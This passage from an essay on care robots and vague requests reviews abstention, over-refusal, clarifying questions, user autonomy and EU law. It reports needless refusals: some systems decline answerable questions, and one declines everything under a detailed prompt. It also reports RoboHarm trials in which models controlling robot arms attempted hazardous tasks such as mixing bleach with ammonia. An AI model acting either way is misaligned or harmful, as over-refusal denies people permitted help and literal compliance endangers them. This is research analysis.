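| A measurement, or an event it did not see | The area of the bedroom | 86% | 99% |
| The ability to touch things | What is inside a closed box | 61% | 99% |
| A true premise | What a teddy bear is made of, when there is none | 40% | 94% |
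| The user's taste | Whether a painting is beautiful | 15% | 75% |
| Which object the user means | What is on "the white cabinet", when there are several | 4% | 89% |
| All types | | 43% | 91% |

The fifth row is the closest to "a little more", and no model scored above 11% on it. A missing measurement is fairly obvious, but when there are several white cabinets, the model finds one that fits and answers. Similarly, a shower robot that interprets "a little more" as "more heat" has a complete and sensible interpretation, with nothing in it to suggest that the person may have wanted more water.

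Other models did worse overall. GPT-5 declined 22% of the unanswerable questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1%. These models are more than a year old, and the figures should not be applied to their successors without testing. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. The largest Qwen3-VL model that Wu and colleagues tested declined 31% of the unanswerable questions without it and 22% with it.

Ambiguous questions also made an agent worse at navigating a simulated home. Its success rate at reaching the right place fell from 77% to 61%, and it processed an average of 51 images instead of 36. In some runs it stopped too early, and in others it wandered.

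Models trained on examples learned that unanswerable questions tend to contain words like "who". Training raised the share of unanswerable questions that one model declined from 27% to 83%, but the share was still 83% when the researchers replaced the images with random ones. A simple program that looked only at the words reached 85%. This pattern is useless in a real home, where the same question can be answerable one day and not the next.

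### Doing what the words say

The best-known recent test of how robots respond to dangerous requests is RoboHarm, which the testing group Robocurve published in September 2026. In the test, three models controlled real two-armed robots, and each model received five plainly hazardous tasks, 20 times each. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in the 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

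According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese press report, the tasks included mixing bleach with ammonia, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster and stabbing a baby doll. GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97% of its trials and refused in 2%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% and attempted the other 80%, so every time it must have refused the same one task and tried the other four. MolmoAct2, an openly available robot model, refused nothing but completed only 6% of its trials, because of clumsiness rather than caution.

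This is a crude form of literal over-compliance. Some trials are debatable, because a model may have recognised that the baby was a doll. More importantly, the requests were clear, so RoboHarm doesn't test ambiguity, and a robot that refused all five tasks could still misunderstand "a little more".

*RoboSafe* (2025) supports the same conclusion. On average, household agents without a guardrail refused 2.33% of unsafe instructions, which included putting a fork in a microwave and turning it on. *RoboSafe* also tests safe instructions. RoboHarm has none, so a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score on RoboHarm.

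### Refusing what is safe

Over-caution is easy to produce. Wu and colleagues tried adding a prompt about abstaining to the models' instructions, and the models then declined far more of the unanswerable questions. They also declined far more of the answerable ones. Because the test has equal numbers of both, the published recall (the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined) and precision (the share of its refusals that were right) give the rate of needless refusals:

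needless refusals = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a general prompt, the calculation is 0.759 × 0.432 / 0.568 = 0.58. The table shows the same calculation for other set-ups, including HM-EQA, an agent that explores a simulated home before answering.

| System | Declined when it should | Declined when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 4% |
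| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a general prompt | 76% | 58% |
| HM-EQA | 27% | 21% |
| HM-EQA with a detailed prompt | 99% | 100% |

The difference between the two columns measures how well a system tells the cases apart. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 20 percentage points without the prompt and 18 with it. The prompt made the model decline more often but did not make it better at detecting what was missing. With the detailed prompt, HM-EQA declined almost everything.

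These are refusals to answer questions, and a robot may behave differently when someone asks it to act. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) comes closer to that situation, with 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones as a control. Three annotators agreed on whether every scene was dangerous, so the labels seem sound. But 12 safe scenes are too few to measure over-caution well. An agent that needlessly refuses 22% of safe requests would still have about a one in 20 chance of refusing none of the 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Detecting a refusal rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 safe scenes.

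*Look Before You Jump In* also sorts refusals by their reason. Most of the annotators attributed 78 of 100 sampled refusals to safety. The rest had other causes, such as the agent failing to carry out the task. Any test that only counts refusals will therefore credit some robots with noticing a danger when they just couldn't do the task.

### The same words in different scenes

A fair test would use the same words in pairs of scenes that call for different actions. A system could then not choose the right action from the wording alone, and it could not pass by always obeying or always refusing.

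| Words | One scene | The other scene |
|---|---|---|
| "A little more" | The spray is on the person's back, and they have just said they are cold: add heat | The spray has slipped onto the wall: move it back |
| "A little more" | The valve is fully open, and they are shivering: add heat | The valve is half open, and they have said nothing else: ask |
| "More" | The person has swallowed: bring the next spoonful | The person is still chewing: wait |
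| "Take the wheelchair away" | The person is settled in bed for the night: take it | The person is about to get up: check first |

A robot would pass a pair only if it got both scenes right. If one scene in each pair calls for action and the other for holding back, a robot that always acts or always holds back gets 50% of the scenes right but passes no pairs. The results should also report the two kinds of error separately, because a scald does more harm than a cold shower.

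*JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a test on a real robot with 11 tabletop tasks that share the same objects and containers, so the robot can't tell from the camera alone which task the person wants. The test changes the scene and the wording separately. Adding scenes in which the right response is to ask or wait would bring the test close to what care work needs.

To find out why a robot fails a pair, researchers could rerun each scene with a written description instead of camera input. If the robot then does the right thing, the problem was perception. If it still does the wrong thing, the problem is its judgment. They could also ask it afterwards where the spray was pointing, to catch cases where it had the right information but still moved wrongly. The method of control also matters. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to control the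 same kinds of robot, from direct motor commands to more abstract ones. If a model fails with motor commands but passes when it can use a command like "move the spray to the shoulder", its problem is controlling the movement.

The people in the scenes should include some who sit unusually still, speak unclearly or have an oxygen tube or a dressing, since a robot that has only seen healthy volunteers may mistake a resident's normal appearance for an emergency, or miss a real one. If a system passed nearly all the pairs with such people, it would be reasonable to let it choose between heat and water by itself. If it failed mainly on the pairs where it should ask, as the abstention results suggest it might, the designer would have to give it a fixed list of situations in which it must ask.

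## Does asking prevent errors, and how much of it will people accept?

A list of situations in which the robot must ask is useful only if the answers improve what the robot does. People who favour asking argue that a question takes two seconds and may prevent a scald. Sceptics reply that the robot will also ask on hundreds of mornings when its guess was right, and that people will soon say yes to whatever it proposes. Both could be right if questions prevent many errors in the first week and hardly any by the third month. Robot experiments usually cover a single session, so the best evidence on what happens later comes from hospitals.

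### The same task with and without questions

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a small model to control a simulated robot that fetches household objects. In the Ask-to-Act task, someone says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size or location. In homes it had not seen during training, it succeeded 89.8% of the time. The same model trained without questions succeeded 33.7% of the time, slightly less often than a program that picked a cup at random and then moved it without error (37.3%).

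The gap is so wide partly because nothing in the home shows which cup the user wants, so a robot that can't ask has to guess. A shower robot with records of forty showers starts with a better guess, so its questions would probably prevent fewer errors. The user in Ask-to-Act was also a program that knew the right answer. A person might have tired of the questions, because the robot asked 2.6 times as many as it needed. The robot's success rate rose when it could ask more questions without a penalty, so a designer who measures only success will tend to build a robot that pesters people.

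In *CLARA*, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) tested clarifying questions on six people. The participants gave vague requests such as "tidy the desk up", and the systems produced a picture of the finished scene without moving any real objects. When Gemini 2.0, a Google model current at the time of the work in early 2025, drew the picture directly from the request, participants rated how well it matched their intentions at 1.40 out of 5. When a chatbot first asked where things should go and gave Gemini the answers, the rating rose to 2.97. The same model drew both sets of pictures, so the questions probably explain most of the improvement, though 2.97 is only about the middle of the scale. Satisfaction with the interaction also rose, from 1.30 to 3.17, so these six people don't seem to have resented the questions.

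*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) tested a real robot arm that picked up banana, carrot and cantaloupe for 19 people and could ask them how to angle the fork. One version never asked, one always asked, and a third asked only when the risk of choosing badly outweighed the effort it expected the question to cause. This selective version mostly asked about the banana, which is soft and harder to pick up. Its success rate was 26% higher than that of the version that never asked and slightly lower than that of the version that always asked, but it added 47% less workload than always asking.

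### Why a high asking rate proves little

In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only agent to judge when a question is worth asking. They ran the agent repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, letting it continue as it liked in some runs and making it ask a particular question in others. The value of that question is the average difference in results between the two sets of runs.

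In one test, Huang and colleagues mixed complete and underspecified instructions. The trained agent asked a question about 85.6% of the underspecified ones, but an agent that questioned every instruction would score 100% on this measure. They therefore also report judgment accuracy, which counts both asking about underspecified instructions and going ahead with complete ones as correct. It rose from 65.74% before training to 83.95% after.

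Judgment accuracy can also hide a lot of needless questions. If u is the share of instructions that are underspecified, and s is the share of complete ones that the agent carries out without asking, then:

0.8395 = 0.856u + s(1 − u)

If half of the instructions were underspecified, the agent would needlessly question about 18% of the complete ones. If nine in ten were underspecified, it would needlessly question 31% of the complete ones, and an agent that always asked would beat it with a score of 90%. A resident would notice needless questions every day, so evaluators should report them separately.

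An agent can also ask questions and still get the task wrong. On average, the trained agent recovered 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance. In another test, the user asked about the order of adjectives but wrongly stated that it depends on word length. Three agents asked questions, but only the CLEAT agent questioned this rule. The other two applied it and answered incorrectly. A shower robot would make a similar mistake if it asked "One degree or two?" when the person wanted more water.

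### Questions that are easier to answer

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, tried to make a robot's questions easier. Their method asks about the feature, such as colour, that best separates the possible objects. If several features tie, it uses the one people find easiest to remember, based on a survey of 1,200 people. Crowd workers then looked at photographs from a university campus, answered three versions of a question about which object they wanted, and ranked the versions by ease.

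| How the system chose its question | Object identified from the answer | Average rank for ease (1 is easiest, 3 is hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| A vision-language model asked whatever it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The model chose one feature to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| The new method chose the feature | 88.5% | 1.36 |

People found the second kind of question easier than the first, but their answers identified the object less often. A robot that asks only simple questions may therefore not learn which object the person means. The researchers tested one question per photograph and assumed that the system had detected the objects correctly. They did not measure whether people tired of answering, or whether any of the questions would be easy for someone with dementia.

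In the survey, size was the hardest feature to remember for all six kinds of object. This may be a hint that "Warmer, or more water?" is easier to answer than "One degree or two?", though remembering a book's size is quite different from judging a shower's heat.

### What a question costs a disabled person

The time it takes to answer is a poor measure of burden. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed ten adults with partial or complete paralysis videos of a robot working in a kitchen, then collected their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took about four minutes and free comments about six, but participants found the comments less demanding, mentally and physically. The third method, choosing between pairs of robot settings, required 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes, when they had done about 41 and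 many were severely fatigued. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Some people in the shower may likewise prefer one open question to a string of quick yes-or-no questions.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the effort of answering a robot's questions by having people answer them online, sometimes while doing sums or transcribing a video. The average workload was 0.40 for a group of 14 people with mobility limitations and three therapists imitating such limitations, and 0.36 for 89 other people, a statistically significant but small difference.

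In simulation, the choice of workload data had a large effect on the selective version of the robot, which used these data to decide when to ask. With a workload model based on the 89 other people, it asked a question for about 87% of foods and had an average success rate of 0.67 per attempt. With the model based on the disabled people and therapists, it asked for about 33% of foods and its success rate fell to 0.34. The researchers also calculated a combined score that rewards success and subtracts added workload. Under the second model, the scores differed negligibly, at 0.342 for selective asking, 0.354 for never asking and 0.359 for always asking. Asking disabled people fewer questions to reduce their workload may therefore mean the robot feeds them less well, with no clear overall benefit.

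The one disabled person in the real feeding trial, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, reported low effort with all three versions. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be because the person often asks for help in daily life and the questions were simple. That is plausible, but other people may react differently. Studies of assistive robots are usually too small to show whether they do; the same paper reports a median of six disabled participants.

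These results also don't extend to everyone who needs help in the shower. Participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues scored an average of 33.9 out of 35 on a test of cognitive function, so the results are weak evidence about people with dementia, who may forget the first option before they hear the second. Someone with slurred speech can have to repeat an answer several times. If the robot understands 40% of their attempts, they will need 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average. The same people may also find it hardest to correct a wrong guess, so it would be a mistake simply to stop asking them.

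Timing also affects the burden. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a task caused more errors, delay and anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. It also describes one by Mannem and colleagues in which people rated robots that interrupted them as less usable. A shower robot should therefore ask its routine questions before it starts rinsing someone's hair, while the person can still hear and has no shampoo in their eyes.

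### Warnings that doctors click past

Hospitals have long used prescribing software that interrupts doctors to warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctors can usually override these warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the software in two Saudi hospitals produced more than three alerts for every inpatient drug order, and that staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

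Many of these overrides are sensible, for example because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4 and 100% of overrides to be appropriate. The override rate alone is therefore as hard to interpret as CLEAT's asking rate:

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly dismissed |
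|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses in intensive care | 93% | 88.8% | 0.93 × 0.112 = 10% |
| Doses for outpatients with poor kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% | 0.782 × 0.706 = 55% |

The outpatient doctors overrode fewer alerts but wrongly dismissed over five times as large a share of them.

Alerts can prevent some errors even when users override many of them. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* cites an American hospital where dose alerts for psychiatric drugs reduced the rate of tenfold dosing errors from 5% to 3%. It also reports little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts people will tolerate before they stop paying attention, known as alert fatigue.

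Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. The first is overload, when people have too much work and too many alerts to sort through. In a British study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The second is desensitisation, when people see the same alert repeatedly. A shower robot probably won't ask enough questions to overload anyone, but it could easily ask the same one every morning.

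The hospital override rates don't apply directly to the shower. An alert interrupts a doctor who has already made a decision, and the patient bears the consequences if the doctor ignores it. In the shower, the person who answers the question soon feels the result, and a question like "Warmer, or more water?" helps them get what they asked for. A daily request to confirm 40 °C is much closer to a hospital alert, because the person has to approve a setting that is nearly always right.

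### Checks that become routine

Hospitals also have nurses check each other's work before giving certain drugs. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which there were 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs given with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. That is about one error prevented for every 1,160 double checks.

The second check is often a formality. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites research in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. The second nurse usually already knew what the first had found, and such checks did not significantly reduce errors. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw little point in repeating the whole process when the dose hasn't changed,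 because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

A robot that says "I'll make it two degrees warmer. All right?" gives the person the answer before asking them to check it, much as the first nurse does. "Warmer, or more water?" requires them to supply the information, and if they reply "yes", the robot can tell that they may not have been listening. Some people may just repeat the first option, which the robot could detect by changing the order from day to day. Clarification therefore seems the better check when there are only two or three options, even if the robot is fairly sure.

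Read-back, in which the listener repeats an instruction, has a good reputation in aviation and medicine, but studies of it often don't measure whether it prevents errors. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 hospital staff about it. Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, recorded whether emergency teams gave complete, audible orders and confirmed them. *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* cites evidence that teams that confirm messages work faster, but this doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* found that trauma teams mostly confirmed messages with "yes" or "OK", which doesn't show what the listener heard.

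Some errors remain even when an order is read back perfectly. *Human factors in resuscitation* describes a simulated emergency with a child, in which doctors gave 125 drug orders. Nine had the wrong dose, and staff caught only five of these errors before giving the drug. A nurse who accurately repeats a wrong dose may prompt the doctor to notice it, but can just as easily reinforce it. In another 21 orders, the doctor gave no exact dose, so there was no number to read back.

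### When the robot is nearly always right

Each confirmation prevents fewer errors as the robot improves. Suppose its plan is wrong in one shower out of 50, and the person notices 90% of wrong plans when the robot states them. The robot then has to ask for confirmation about 50/0.9 = 56 times to prevent one error. If the person gets used to the confirmations and notices only 20% of wrong plans, it has to ask 250 times. If the robot then improves so that only one plan in 500 is wrong, but the person still notices only 20%, it has to ask 2,500 times, which would take almost seven years at one shower a day.

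A more accurate robot could also make people less attentive, since they would have even less reason to expect a mistake. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a similar effect in hospitals, where false alarms can lead staff to override alerts out of habit and miss real dangers. The percentages may differ in a bathroom, but the risk seems real enough to test before anyone relies on a daily "All right?" as a safeguard.

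### A trial that counts automatic yeses

Researchers would have to follow people for months to settle the disagreement. Each resident could spend several weeks with each of three versions of the robot, in random order. One would act in small steps and never ask, another would ask only when it judged a question worthwhile, and the third would confirm every change. All three would have the same temperature limit and respond immediately to "stop".

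The researchers should count burns, falls and near misses, as well as showers that residents abandoned or that left them cold. Serious injuries would probably be too rare to compare between versions. If 30 residents took 100 showers each with one version and nobody was scalded, the true risk could still be as high as about one scald in 1,000 showers. Wrong changes that the resident or a carer had to correct would be more common, and so easier to compare.

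The researchers should also record every question that gets no answer and how long each one leaves the person waiting, wet and uncomfortable. To detect when people say yes automatically, the robot could occasionally propose something plainly wrong, such as "I'll make it cooler. All right?" after a request for warmth. It would never act on the false proposal, even if the person said yes. Residents, or someone entitled to decide for them, would have to agree to this beforehand, and the researchers should leave out anyone it might distress. They could measure how quickly attention fades by comparing the share of false proposals that people catch in the first week and the twelfth.

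For the version that asks selectively, the researchers could borrow the paired comparison from CLEAT. The robot would add half a degree and wait, instead of asking, on a random half of the occasions when it would ask. This would show how many errors the questions prevent beyond those that small steps prevent, and whether people find answering more tiring than repeating "a little more". They could also vary the timing of the questions. *ProCompNav* (2026) compares a long wait followed by several questions in a row with shorter waits and questions at regular intervals.

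The participants should include people with dementia, impaired speech or hearing loss, and the researchers should report results for each group separately, because questions could do more harm than good for one group even if they help on average. If residents still caught nine in ten false proposals after three months, a designer could reasonably require confirmation for many actions. If they caught only half, the robot should ask for confirmation only for the few actions that small steps can't make safe, such as giving an extra dose of a drug.

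## Who may decide that a little more is too much?

A resident is sitting under running water at 41 °C and says "a little more". The robot asks whether she wants it hotter, and she says yes, 42. The request is now clear, but 42 °C is above the robot's limit.

The four answers differ in who decides that a little more is too much. With a command table, whoever wrote the table decides. With contextual inference, the system itself may decide, if its context model covers what is good for the resident as well as what she wants. A robot that asks before acting mostly leaves the decision to her. One that moves in small steps leaves it to her only up to the limit, beyond which whoever set the limit decides.

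### Dignity and risk

The case for the user's authority starts from the fact that adults at home run the shower as hot as they like without having to justify it. Someone who needs help holding the shower head has lost some strength, but that doesn't justify taking away their choice of temperature.

The best-known version of this argument is Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske, who ran an association in Omaha for children with such disabilities, had toured Sweden and Denmark to see how services let people take ordinary risks. In Stockholm, youth clubs took members to an unfamiliar part of the city and expected them to find their own way home. In a workshop in Örebro, 15 deaf men and adolescents with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. They could not hear when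 a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it.

Perske also noticed that safety rules often applied only to disabled people. Some local governments required an outside fire escape and special wiring before a small group of them could live in a two-storey house, but required neither if a staff member's family moved in. A 41 °C limit that applies to the resident's water but not to the nurse's shower at home is the same kind of rule.

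He wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to their abilities, and warned of "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". His evidence is stories from a study tour, without injury figures, so we can't tell from it how much danger the new freedoms added. The foreman's solution is still useful for the shower. If a resident has little feeling in her legs, the robot can read out the temperature and let her test the water with her hand, which makes up for the missing sense and leaves the decision to her.

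Interviews suggest that people who use assistive robots want this kind of control. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of blind people and a guide robot, all participants wanted to be able to intervene, and one said that "people should be the ones in control". The review *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites research in which many older adults preferred systems that act only on request. Caregivers may value this control less. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older participants rated control over the robot, and being able to switch it off for privacy, as more important than caregivers did.

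Users can feel in control of a robot without giving it orders. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed comments on two feeding robots. One paused the spoon when sensors in the user's glasses detected chewing or speech, and the other changed its approach when the user's face showed discomfort. Most of the relevant comments, 11 of 15 for the first robot and 13 of 15 for the second, described feeling in control because the robot responded to the user. "It stopped when I wanted to," said one participant with a motor impairment. Only 2 of the 43 participants had such impairments, so the study provides limited evidence about the people who would depend on the robots.

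These studies are about when and how a robot acts, and people who want to be able to stop a robot may still want it to have limits. But a robot that feels too restrictive may go unused. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) cites evidence that disabled people's sense of control affects whether they intend to use care robots. A resident who gives up on the robot and showers alone may be in more danger than she would be at 42 °C.

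### What a limit protects against

The case for limits rests partly on the duty of care. A care home that puts a person under a shower she can't step out of is responsible for how hot the water is. She may not feel that it is too hot, or may be too confused to connect the heat with her dizziness. Staff may also know that her new blood pressure tablets make fainting more likely when she doesn't.

These reasons don't all justify the same response. If the resident lacks a fact, the nurse can tell her and leave the decision to her. If she can't feel the heat, she can still decide, but she needs a person or device to measure it. Overruling her is easiest to defend if she can't understand or weigh the risk even with help. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) similarly distinguishes a person's right to decide without interference from the situation of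 someone who lacks the abilities needed for a sound decision.

English law takes a similar approach. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, carers must presume that an adult can make a decision until someone shows otherwise. The person has to be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate the choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so somebody who can't manage her savings may still be able to choose her lunch. An unwise choice does not by itself prove incapacity.

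Clinicians don't always put safety first either. The ethics blog post *dignity of risk* (2011) describes the care of people with lasting depression and suicidal thoughts that treatment could not fully remove. Clinicians had to work out with these patients and their families how much risk to accept.

A limit also protects the resident from the machine's errors. Her agreement to water at 42 °C does not cover the 46 °C that a faulty valve or a misheard word might produce. Raising the limit for her should therefore mean resetting it to 42 °C and having the valve enforce the new limit. If people can adjust the limit but the robot cannot, much of the apparent conflict between autonomy and safety disappears.

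Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that a robot should not overrule a competent older person on its own judgment unless a human supervises it. In her example, a robot has information that its user should avoid salt. A relative might have some standing to keep the salt from her, because their relationship can make such interference acceptable. Liedo takes this point from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues that a robot can't have that kind of relationship. A parent may stop a child from eating sweets, but it is much less clear that a stranger may. Liedo adds that the user will still have family and health workers around her, so there is no need to leave such conflicts to a machine.

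Liedo's argument seems right for a choice such as salt, which can wait for a conversation. It is harder to apply if the resident is slumping off her seat and still saying "more", since the robot has to act before anyone arrives. Turning off the water and calling for help is still defensible, because the interruption lasts a minute and puts a person in charge. The argument doesn't count against the 41 °C valve either, because a nurse chose that limit. She is the one restricting the resident, and the resident can take it up with her.

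### A competent person wants 42 °C

The resident has the authority to take this risk with her own body, but the care home has the authority over what its equipment delivers. If it refuses her request, it must give her a reason.

The robot should hold the water at 41 °C and tell the resident, "This is 41, the limit your nurse set. I can't go higher, but I can call her." It could also offer something within the limit, such as a stronger flow. The nurse can then explain the risk of fainting, check for reduced feeling in the skin, and reset the limit to 42 °C if the resident still wants it and local rules allow it. British guidance leaves some room for this, because 41 °C is its recommended maximum, not its absolute maximum. But in a hospital that limits its showers to 41 °C, the nurse would also have to refuse, or ask whoever sets the policy.

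If the resident lives in her own home and bought the robot herself, there may be no nurse to ask. She should then be able to change the limit, within what the valve can safely supply, but through a separate setting before the shower. She can think about 42 °C more clearly when she isn't light-headed from the heat.

### A person with dementia asks for more food

Twenty minutes after lunch, a man with dementia tells a feeding robot that he would like some more. He may have forgotten the meal, or lunch may have been small. The robot should not treat the request as a symptom. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person who can remember the relevant facts only briefly may still be able to make a decision, and deciding to have a yoghurt doesn't require weighing much information.

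Unless his care plan rules it out, the robot should offer a small portion: "You had soup at half past twelve. Would you like a yoghurt as well?" This reminds him of a meal he may have forgotten without using it as a reason to refuse him. If the reminder upsets him, the robot can leave it out next time. It should not tell him the kitchen is closed when it isn't. It should record the yoghurt so that staff know what he has eaten.

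If he has a swallowing disorder, or diabetes that makes the timing of food important, a carer needs to be involved in the decision. If staff have found that he can't make this particular decision, the people responsible for his care decide in his best interests, taking account of what he wants and has always liked. The robot should then explain in simple words that it can't bring more now, and call someone. It should also call if he asks for a third time in an hour, because he could be thirsty, lonely, or in pain that he can't describe any other way.

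Liedo discusses a type of robot designed for people who are not dependent on care, and she would regard a user who had lost the capacity to make autonomous decisions as no longer suitable for it. That rule would be too blunt for feeding robots because it would exclude some of the people who most need help with eating, including many who can still say what they want for lunch.

### A daughter asks for more pain relief

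A woman is asleep after surgery, and her daughter tells the bedside system, "She's in pain, give her a little more." Being her daughter gives her no authority over the dose. Some hospitals authorise a relative to press the pump's button. A legal power of attorney may let the daughter consent to treatment if her mother can't, but it doesn't let her prescribe. Even if she had the authority, that wouldn't show whether her mother is breathing well enough for another dose.

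The system should refuse the dose, say that it has done so, and call a nurse straight away. It should tell the nurse that the daughter thinks her mother is in pain, since the daughter may have seen her wince or heard her groan. The nurse can check the patient's breathing and wake her if necessary. If the patient is dying and her care team has agreed in advance that a relative may give doses, the system should follow that plan, including its limits and checks.

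The system should tell the daughter that no dose went in, because otherwise she may sit waiting for it to work. She isn't automatically entitled to hear how much morphine her mother has had today. Her mother can decide whether to share that when she wakes up, and should also be told that her daughter asked.

### Saying no out loud

Suppose the shower is at 40.8 °C and a resident asks for "a little more", which normally means half a degree. The robot adds the 0.2 degrees it is allowed to add and says nothing. She feels hardly any change and asks again, and this time nothing happens. She can't object to the limit because she doesn't know there is one.

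The robot's records will also show 41 °C as her preference, unless the robot separately logs requests that reach the limit. If her requests reached the limit on 20 mornings out of 30, the nurse has a good reason to reconsider it.

If the robot explains a refusal, she can dispute it. It might say, "The water is at 41 now, which is the most your nurse allows. Shall I ask her about it?" This tells her what the robot did, why, who made the rule, and how to get it changed. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture, similarly asked that the furniture get confirmation before it moved or closed a drawer, and say what it would do and why. After a week of showers, the robot may only need to say, "That's the limit."

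Even well-explained refusals do harm if there are too many of them. *GrandGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests for chatbots that older people use, lists refusing harmless requests as a threat to their autonomy, and describes the challenge as protecting them "without assuming incapacity". In care homes, a scald leads to an incident report but a month of lukewarm showers doesn't, so a home that relies only on these reports will keep lowering the temperature limit and never find a reason to raise it. Counting refusals would help to correct this.

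### What the law requires, and from when

The European Union has the most detailed rules on AI in such products, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses of AI, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because of delays in writing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared and the rest were still in development. Existing product safety law applies in the meantime.

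The amendment also separated two kinds of product that the same care home might use. Machinery, which would normally include a shower robot, will get its AI requirements through the EU's Machinery Regulation. Medical devices, such as a pain pump, stay under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from an industry association, criticizes this double burden, though the amendment lets the European Commission remove some of the overlap.

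| | Shower robot sold as machinery | AI pain pump sold as a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the high-risk AI requirements | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them | The AI Act, alongside the Medical Device Regulation |
| Date by which they apply | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act duties for the care home or hospital | None in the list that the Commission must carry over | From 2 August 2028 |

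The last row could make a practical difference. According to the European Commission's summary in *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI must follow the instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The Commission must carry over requirements on design, quality management, record-keeping by manufacturers and the reporting of serious incidents into machinery law, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. A home could therefore have stricter AI duties for its pump than for its shower, unless national care law imposes similar duties.

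A separate thermostatic valve may determine whether the shower's language model counts as high-risk. The amended definition of a safety component covers parts meant to prevent harm and parts whose failure endangers people, but under the regulation's preamble, AI intended only for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. A manufacturer whose shower has the valve could argue that the model only assists the user, since a misheard word can't scald anyone. That argument fails without the valve, and it is weaker if the same model also moves the arm.

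The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But the organisation chooses those people, and the article does not expressly give the same power to the person being showered. A care home could give the only stop button to a nurse down the corridor and still comply with the wording. A good designer would give the resident a button too, and make sure that stopping the robot also shuts off the water, since a robot that freezes with the spray running is not in a safe state.

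None of this settles who is liable when someone is injured after the robot obeys a command. If the nurse explained the risk, set the limit to 42 °C and the resident fainted at 42, it is hard to see what the manufacturer did wrong. If the valve let through water at 46 °C, her consent to 42 is no defence for the manufacturer or for whoever maintained the valve. If the robot applied her neighbour's limit, the fault could lie in the software or in how staff entered the records. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for defects in the software as well as the hardware.

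To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know who set the limit, what the robot told the resident, what she answered and how hot the water was. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the directive, so a home that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum may be unable to show what happened.
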